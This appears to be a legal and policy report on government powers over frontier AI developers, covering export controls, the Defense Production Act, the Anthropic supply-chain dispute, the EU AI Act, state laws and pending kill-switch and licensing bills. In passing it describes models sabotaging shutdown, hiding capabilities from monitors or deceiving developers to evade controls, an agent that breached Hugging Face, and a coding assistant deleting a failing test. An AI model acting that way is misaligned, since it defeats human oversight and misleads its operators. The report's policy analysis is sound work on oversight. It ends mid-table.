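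Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. The first, section 744.22 of the regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order covered foreigners from every country, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve even a Canadian software engineer. Lutnick also did not explain what military-intelligence use he had in mind. The second provision, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and it fits a worldwide order better.

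Even so, the department can license only exports, and it isn't obvious that Anthropic was exporting anything. The letter covered sending the model out of the country and "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. If a chipmaker in Seattle shows controlled blueprints to an Indian engineer on its staff, the law treats this as a shipment to India.

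Suppose a French student in Boston asks Fable 5 to explain a contract. The student sees the answer but not the model's weights, design or source code, which stay on Anthropic's servers. To call this a deemed export, the department would have to say that Anthropic had released the model's technology to the student.

Harvard Law Review calls that reading a considerable stretch. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

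The department's best reply is that access to a model's answers may amount to access to the model, because someone could reproduce much of its ability by asking it an enormous number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this, which is called distillation. But ordinary software raises a similar problem, since a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code, the version a computer runs, to the source code a programmer wrote. The deemed-export rule nevertheless excludes object code, so it would be odd to treat chatbot answers more strictly.

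This comparison applies only to users inside the United States, because sending controlled object code abroad counts as an export. If Anthropic sends only an answer to a student in Paris, the question is whether it has exported anything controlled.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government. He considered three things that it might be controlling: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the model itself. Weights fit the law most easily, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. As for answers, the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. He doubted that access was an export at all, and he noted that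 in January the House had felt it necessary to pass a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to cover remote use of controlled technology.

Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and its text did not support his theory about answers. As Harvard Law Review observes, Lutnick restricted the two models by name and did not identify any controlled item that their answers might help to build. Most answers would have nothing to do with such an item. To justify a blanket ban, the government would therefore have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point the two sides disputed.

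The essay's argument about this particular letter is the stronger one, but a narrower letter might survive a legal challenge. Commerce could require a licence only for answers containing certain attack code, or only for users linked to military intelligence in the listed countries. A developer could probably obey either order without switching off its model, so the changes that strengthen the department's legal position would also make the order much less like a pause.

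Other routes also have problems. A Biden administration rule put model weights on the export control list, but Trump's Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025. The Treasury's sanctions rules already restrict some cloud services for Russia, but the sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers.

#### The lawsuit that ended early

Anthropic obeyed the letter and did not challenge it in court, but its customer Legion did. Legion is an American company that builds software for litigators, and it had Canadian developers working from Canada. It sued in Washington on 23 June, saying that the loss of Fable 5 was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

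Legion argued that no export classification covers a model hosted in the cloud and that Anthropic had cut it off only under threat of enforcement, according to Hale's *'Way out of line'* (2026). It also claimed that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) noted. That claim mattered because Congress has exempted decisions under the act from the usual court review of agency action. A challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, not just that their decision was poorly reasoned.

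No judge ruled on any of this. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order. The legal theory is therefore still untested, and Commerce could try it again.

### Could export controls bind every developer?

Nothing prevents Commerce from sending the same letter to five developers at once. All five would then have to stop serving foreigners without any agreement among them, which would avoid the antitrust problem that makes a private pause risky. In June, however, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities. That left Anthropic in the position of a developer that pauses alone and loses business to its rivals.

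At least one rival limited a release at around the same time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. No order to OpenAI has become public. The company may have cooperated because it agreed about the risk, or because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit watchdog has since sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models. This allegation is hard to rule out because "is informed" letters can be confidential.

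A second letter might also have less effect than the first. American users lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig has advised companies to review how they control foreign nationals' access to frontier models, and developers have an incentive to do the same. Once a developer can check nationality quickly, it can comply with an identical letter and keep the model running for tens of millions of Americans. The public would then get much less protection from a dangerous model, since many hackers are American.

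Training is harder to restrict, because a company could continue with a team of citizens and permanent residents, although losing its foreign researchers would slow it down. Testing is easier to require, because BIS can attach conditions to the licences it grants. It could refuse to license any developer's foreign sales of a new model until CAISI has tested the model. This conditional mandate would put strong pressure on frontier developers, since few could give up all their sales outside the United States. But it would rely on the same disputed idea that foreign access is an export.

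### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act has a clearer connection to information, because section 705 lets the president find out what industry is doing.

President Biden relied on the Act in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model weights and how the company protected them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. The order did not require companies to pass a test or wait for approval. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule, based on section 705, that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

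Trump ended the reporting duty but did not change the statute, so he or a later president could impose a similar duty without a new law. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports, inspect records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. Congress has specified that this includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

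The main argument for the 2023 reports rests on that clause. If the armed forces depend on frontier models, officials studying the defence industry have good reason to ask whether the models are secure and what they can do. Critics of the order replied that Congress meant the Act to get things made in an emergency, and that permanently requiring safety reports from every large developer is ordinary regulation. Their objection is reasonable for reports on, say, whether a chatbot gives biased advice, but much weaker for reports on hacking and biological weapons, which a defence study would naturally cover.

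#### Testing and pooling under section 705

The text clearly covers results that a developer already has. It is less clear whether the government could order new tests. A supporter could say that a model is property and that running test questions through it is a way of inspecting it. Officials doing industry studies also routinely make companies compile new figures, and a test score is arguably one of these. But the statute lists "property" alongside books, records and premises, which inspectors examine as they find them. An order to build a version of a model without safeguards, and to lend the government engineers to run it, would go well beyond that kind of inspection. The safest version would be a standard questionnaire asking each developer how its model performed on a named set of tests. A developer that had not run the tests would have to either run them or report that it had not.

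The government could build an information pool this way, at least for its own use, but sharing it with other developers would be harder. If a company asks for its information to be kept confidential, officials cannot disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. He could probably make that finding for an urgent warning about a flaw in several companies' models, but it would be much harder to justify for a routine exchange of test results.

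Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier model, though an executive might take prison more seriously.

#### Could the Act stop a training run?

Section 705 does not authorise the president to halt anything. A president who wanted a pause would have to use another part of the Act, which lets him put defence orders ahead of other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. For example, he could tell cloud companies to reserve most of their AI chips for military work through the spring, leaving too few for anyone to train a large model.

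The president would need to show that the military wanted the chips, not just that he wished to keep them from Anthropic and OpenAI. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must also find that it is scarce and essential to national defence and that there is no other reasonable way to meet the military's needs. Courts would probably also be sceptical of using a law for increasing production to stop it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress.

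#### Is the Act still in force?

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. The 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, so an allocation order in December 2026 would depend on a later extension. By its own terms, section 705 lasts for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect, which would carry it to September 2027 even without an extension. A developer might contest this, because the Act's general expiry clause also covers section 705. Section 708, on voluntary agreements, is exempt from that clause.

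In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without certain restrictions, but ultimately used a different measure.

### Pressure through government contracts

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain.

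Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes. His department ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The original announcements went further, ordering all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barring defence contractors from any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

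Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In California, the judge called the government's record "slim" and on 27 August set aside the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found that a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith is not an adversary. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and denied it due process.

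On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not to punish Anthropic for its views.

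Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", coming after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", must mean something hostile or deceptive. Otherwise the government could label any contractor a risk for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials disliked. National Law Review adds that even a software company's ability to cut off customers who don't pay might count under the majority's reading of the word. That seems a strong reason to prefer Henderson's view, but the Pentagon also has a serious case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement criticising the California decision, Thayer (2026) argues that an army can't plan operations around a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

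The second designation remains in force for defence contracts but does not exclude Anthropic from the federal government as a whole (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small sample.

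The Pentagon used its buying power to get safety restrictions removed, but an administration with other aims could require joint testing in every federal AI contract and reserve the right to share the results with other suppliers. The supply-chain label would be harder to use for this purpose, because a developer that refuses a test has not manipulated its product. Officials would have to argue that an untested model might contain hidden functions.

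The dispute also gives some idea of how much pressure a purchaser can apply. Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, yet it kept its restrictions. By the time of the September ruling, investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion. Another developer might give up the Pentagon's business to avoid a test or a pause. The government can decline to buy a model until a certain date, but it can't use a purchasing contract to keep a model off the private market if the developer isn't a supplier.

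### Which powers reach testing, pooling and pauses?

| Power | Shared testing | Information pooling | Coordinated pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | As a condition of a licence, if hosted access counts as an export | As a condition of a licence, on the same assumption | Foreign access only, by a letter to each developer; legally doubtful |
| Defense Production Act | Existing results, yes; new tests, arguable | Reports to the government, yes; sharing with rivals, only in limited cases | Nothing in section 705; allocation of chips would be a long shot |
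| Government contracts | Yes, for developers that want the contract | Yes, for developers that want the contract | The government's own purchases, or a contract term that a supplier could refuse |

An administration could combine these powers by using section 705 to collect every developer's results on the same hacking tests, then sending export letters on the same day to each company whose model scored above a chosen level. That is probably the closest the executive could come to a coordinated pause without Congress. But Americans could still use the models, developers could continue training, and the first developer to sue would have a good chance of winning.

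## Which laws already require participation, and what would pending bills add?

The European Union, China and a few American states already require AI developers that do business there to assess their models or report incidents. Almost all of these duties apply to each company separately. Developers send information to a government or publish it, but none of these laws requires them to warn a rival about a danger or to stop work because a rival's model failed a test. Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December 2026. Most of the bills before it would also regulate companies individually, but two could slow or halt all the leading developers together.

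### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever it has its headquarters. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less, a power no American state has, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS.

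Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it using up-to-date, standardised methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The Act doesn't require the developer, which runs these tests itself, to hire an outside evaluator, but the Commission can check the results. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. It can demand access to the model through a software interface or to the source code.

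If the scientists who advise the Commission warned that several new models could attack power grids, the Commission could give all of them the same tasks and compare the scores, which would be shared testing. But it would have to justify each request for access separately, and confidentiality rules limit what it could tell one developer about another's model.

Article 93 goes further and lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

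The Commission could in theory send the same request to five developers on the same day. It would need to show that the measure was necessary and appropriate in each case, which would be hard if only one of the five models had behaved alarmingly. The request would also affect only the European market, so all five developers could continue training, use the models internally and sell them in America.

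The Act does at least stop developers from opting out of testing and reporting. Most leading developers signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Meta refused, but it must still meet the Article 55 duties and persuade the Commission by other means that it does so.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and address catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency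 Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Treasury's voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws would probably not cover such an incident.

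SB 53 does not let California test a model or block its release. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a large AI developer. If a developer earns $50 million a day from a new model, delaying its release by one day to finish a risk assessment would cost $50 million, or 50 times the maximum penalty for skipping the assessment. Bad publicity may well deter developers more than the fine.

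According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for third-party evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, so a developer only has to disclose whether it used one. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also included outside evaluation, but the provision met fierce opposition and is not in the signed text. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

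Illinois's SB 315, which CSIS described in June 2026 as recently approved, kept the requirement that large developers undergo independent audits. The privacy professionals' association IAPP called this the main difference between the Illinois bill and the other two. But separate audits of each company don't test rivals' models by a common method.

### China

China has the strictest control over release, though it mostly concerns a different kind of risk. Since August 2023, anyone who offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. In practice the regulator treats the filing as an approval, and companies wait for it before launching.

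The assessment follows a common technical standard. A company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 and must show that at least 90 percent of the model's answers are acceptable. It must also show that the model refuses nearly all of a set of questions it should refuse. Every provider therefore takes roughly the same test and sends the results to the same regulator, which makes the Chinese system closer to shared safety testing than any of the American state laws.

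Many of the questions concern politics. The standard covers content that undermines state power or "core socialist values", along with discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking. The rules also exempt companies that do not offer their services to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing. Regulators can order corrections to a service that breaks the rules or suspend it, and other laws add fines. Regulators publish the names of approved services but not the test results, so competitors learn only that a rival has passed.

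### Who learns about a danger?

Under all five laws, information mostly goes from developers to officials, and little of it passes between developers. Suppose a company discovers in January 2027 that a common training technique has taught its model to switch off a monitoring system. Under SB 53, it may have to report this to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Other developers that use the same technique would have no right to see the report. The office must publish an annual summary of incidents, but only in anonymous and aggregated form, so those developers might wait until 2028 for a brief mention of the problem. In the meantime, the office can pass reports to other government bodies, but it has no duty to warn the industry.

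Published documents help a little. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that comparable public reports let competitors, as well as researchers and governments, examine how a developer tested its model. But developers can redact trade secrets and security details, and a sensible developer would redact a flaw that others could exploit.

Giving each developer separate duties is less of a drawback for testing, because a law that makes all developers run the same tests puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage, even if they never see one another's results. But information pooling requires someone to pass the information on. A legislature could arrange this quite easily by requiring the agency that receives an urgent report to send a version without trade secrets to every other developer within a few days.

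### Compulsory tests without a veto

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the earliest of the current proposals in Congress for compulsory testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not take part could not deploy its model, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day for deploying it anyway.

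This is a direct order to join shared testing, and a developer that refuses may not deploy its model. But the bar on deployment depends on taking part in the programme, not on passing its tests, so a developer that cooperated fully and got an alarming result could still release the model unless Congress or another agency had some other way to stop it.

OpenAI made a similar choice in a blueprint for federal legislation it published on 2 June 2026. CAISI, which now tests models under voluntary agreements, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had enough staff and expertise. It could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

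Khan, who analysed the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks these terms make a mandatory test close to advisory in practice. If the deadline were 45 days and five companies submitted models in the same month, a centre with enough staff for three evaluations would have to let two models through unexamined. She suggests that a missed deadline should instead lead to a limited extension. That seems a clear improvement, especially if delays by developers in providing access didn't count towards the deadline.

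OpenAI withholds a veto because it wants several sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". Khan accepts that avoiding a government censor has real value, and she thinks disclosure backed by liability for severe harm could work for most risks. She objects to this approach for the worst risks, because a lawsuit cannot undo an engineered epidemic.

She also questions how OpenAI would organise the tests. Its blueprint relies on private assessors certified by CAISI, but hardly any qualified assessors exist, and auditors paid by the companies they examine have a conflict of interest. There are only about five frontier labs, so the government could test the models itself, perhaps sooner. A single government team could also compare rivals' models more easily. Its budget might be a problem, though. Khan reports that an early House draft implied roughly $100 million a year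 for CAISI, and she expects the main difficulties to be hiring experts at industry salaries and building classified computing facilities.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would apply to models already in use. The details below come from the sponsor's draft dated 13 July.

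The bill would cover a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It would cover the company operating that system only if the company offers it to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had spent $300 million on a powerful model but had not yet sold anything would be exempt, as would a company that used its best model only internally. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered systems and companies within 90 days and then every year, so coverage could grow.

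Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off particular users, stop the model from answering, or shut it down completely. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
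- a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could determine that such an incident had occurred and then order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and notify users as far as practicable, and officials would check that it had complied.

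The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force while the Secretary considered the request. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $600 million for a month, and other violations up to $2 million a day. These penalties are much larger than the state ones and would probably be enough to make most developers comply.

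However, the bill would not create a coordinated pause, because the Secretary could give an order only to "the covered entity at issue". A rival could keep running a nearly identical model until the rival had an incident of its own. The bill would not create an information pool for developers either. Companies would report to the Department of Homeland Security, which would not have to warn anyone else in the industry, and the bill exempts non-public submissions from freedom-of-information requests. A small amendment could let the Secretary order checks on similar models at other companies after a serious incident, which would bring the bill much closer to the joint pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023.

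#### The incident that it might not cover

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might not apply to such a case. The breach began during an internal test, which the bill excludes, and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others.

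The department could partly answer the first point, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an attack on another company's servers is plainly outside one. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The second point is harder to answer without changing the definitions. An amendment covering models in internal use and any test that affects outsiders would remove most of the doubt.

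### The arguments over shutdown powers

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS calls the shutdown requirement one of the bill's most controversial provisions and notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes it.

Critics have good reason to worry about mistakes and misuse, because the definition of a loss-of-control scenario could cover almost any model that pursues the wrong goal. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault has arguably done something its operator did not intend. An administration with a grudge against a developer could find many such incidents, and the company would have to obey while it appealed. A court could enforce both the requirement of proportionate action and the duty to report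 each order to Congress, and the reporting duty at least makes a secret shutdown difficult. I would still narrow the definition to unintended goals that create a serious risk of harm.

A sudden shutdown could also cause harm if hospitals or power companies depend on the model. The bill directs the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, along with milder measures such as slowing the model down or moving users to an earlier version. A backup helps only if it exists before the emergency, so the rules would need to require companies to test it.

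Other critics fear that new controls will slow American companies down. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one supporter replies that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will "ship faster" and win customers in high-stakes markets. Another supporter notes that no law guarantees that a company can turn off a malfunctioning system. The second argument is better, because if customers valued an off switch as highly as the first supporter thinks, developers would have good reason to build one without a law.

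### Powers to block a release

The bills that appeared in the autumn would let the government act before an incident. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

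Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo an independent audit every year (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Licensed private verifiers would also continually assess the very largest developers, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. By contrast, the European Commission can only keep a model off the market, not suspend its development.

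Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without a licence, and private verifiers would do the testing. Schiff's September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them. A licensing requirement would do this effectively, because a company that refused to take part could not lawfully release an advanced model.

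Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a much narrower power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

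A judge would be a useful check on a vindictive official, and the draft would apparently rule out another order like the June letter that took Fable 5 offline. But the judge would need evidence that a specific model poses a specific danger, which is hard to produce when tests are inconclusive. The draft predates Amodei's proposals of 30 November. Common Dreams reported that some safety experts still consider those proposals too weak to prevent the most dangerous advances.

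### Bills that could hold back the whole industry

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a coordinated pause that officials could adjust. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the bill on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed about two weeks later.

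Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three bills.

It is also the first to deal directly with the pace of development. CAISI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into building a model. For example, it might allow each developer to at most double its computing power from one training run to the next. If it set the permitted increase at zero for three months, no developer could scale up during that time, so none would fall behind another American company. It is less clear whether the courts would allow this, since Congress would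 have authorised limits on growth but not explicitly a halt.

The bill's timing is a serious weakness because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the limits on growth would begin around September 2028.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would write a halt into the statute itself. It would permanently prohibit systems that outperform people at most intellectual tasks and systems able to destroy humanity or take control away from it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also temporarily stop work on certain advanced models and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. People who recklessly broke the law could go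 to prison for up to 20 years.

According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the temporary halt would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and last until a federal review process was working. This is fully a coordinated pause, because it would bind every American developer above that threshold without requiring any finding about a particular model. But it has no fixed end date. If the new department took three years to hire its staff, the pause would last three years, and developers abroad could meanwhile carry on. The sponsors want international agreements to cover foreign developers, but those agreements are not assured.

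### Would a federal law replace the state laws?

Congress can pre-empt, or displace, state laws by setting either a ceiling, which state requirements may not exceed, or a floor, which they may. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its stricter 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

By December 2026 no federal statute had pre-empted the state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission has since argued,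 in a proposed policy statement, that federal rules already displace some state laws.

These measures have legal limits. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor the FTC can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The group is right about the executive order, because a president cannot repeal a state statute. Whether the FTC can override one is less certain, because valid federal regulations can override conflicting state rules. A lawsuit over Colorado's AI Act might have tested the administration's position, but Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled.

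Supporters of pre-emption want to spare companies the cost of conflicting rules. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, the head of the industry group CCIA, warned that small businesses might withdraw services from states where compliance was too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to bar states from legislating for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Schruers's point about small firms applies more to ordinary consumer rules than to SB 53, whose heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue.

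The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revised version instead sets a minimum standard that states can exceed. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. The country's governors want to keep their authority over how people use AI but accept that the federal government should oversee national and international risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

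OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft would both override some state laws. Khan warns that if Congress abolished the state duties before CAISI had working tests, developers might have fewer obligations for several years than they do now. Congress could avoid this gap by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal replacement was ready.

### What could pass?

The Kill Switch Act is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It had 12 cosponsors by 19 October, two of them Republicans, according to the tracking site PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act* page. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced.

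Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A stand-alone bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. If President Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him, including at least 11 Republican senators and, on the current count, about 31 Republican representatives.

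Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes but that overriding a veto would be very hard. He sees possible supermajorities for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches, and suggests attaching such measures to bills Congress has to pass anyway. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), also sees openings for bipartisan laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain. So reporting duties and shutdown powers over individual companies have a better chance than a limit on the whole industry's pace.

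### The laws and bills compared

| Law or proposal | Testing | Who receives the information | Power to pause | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
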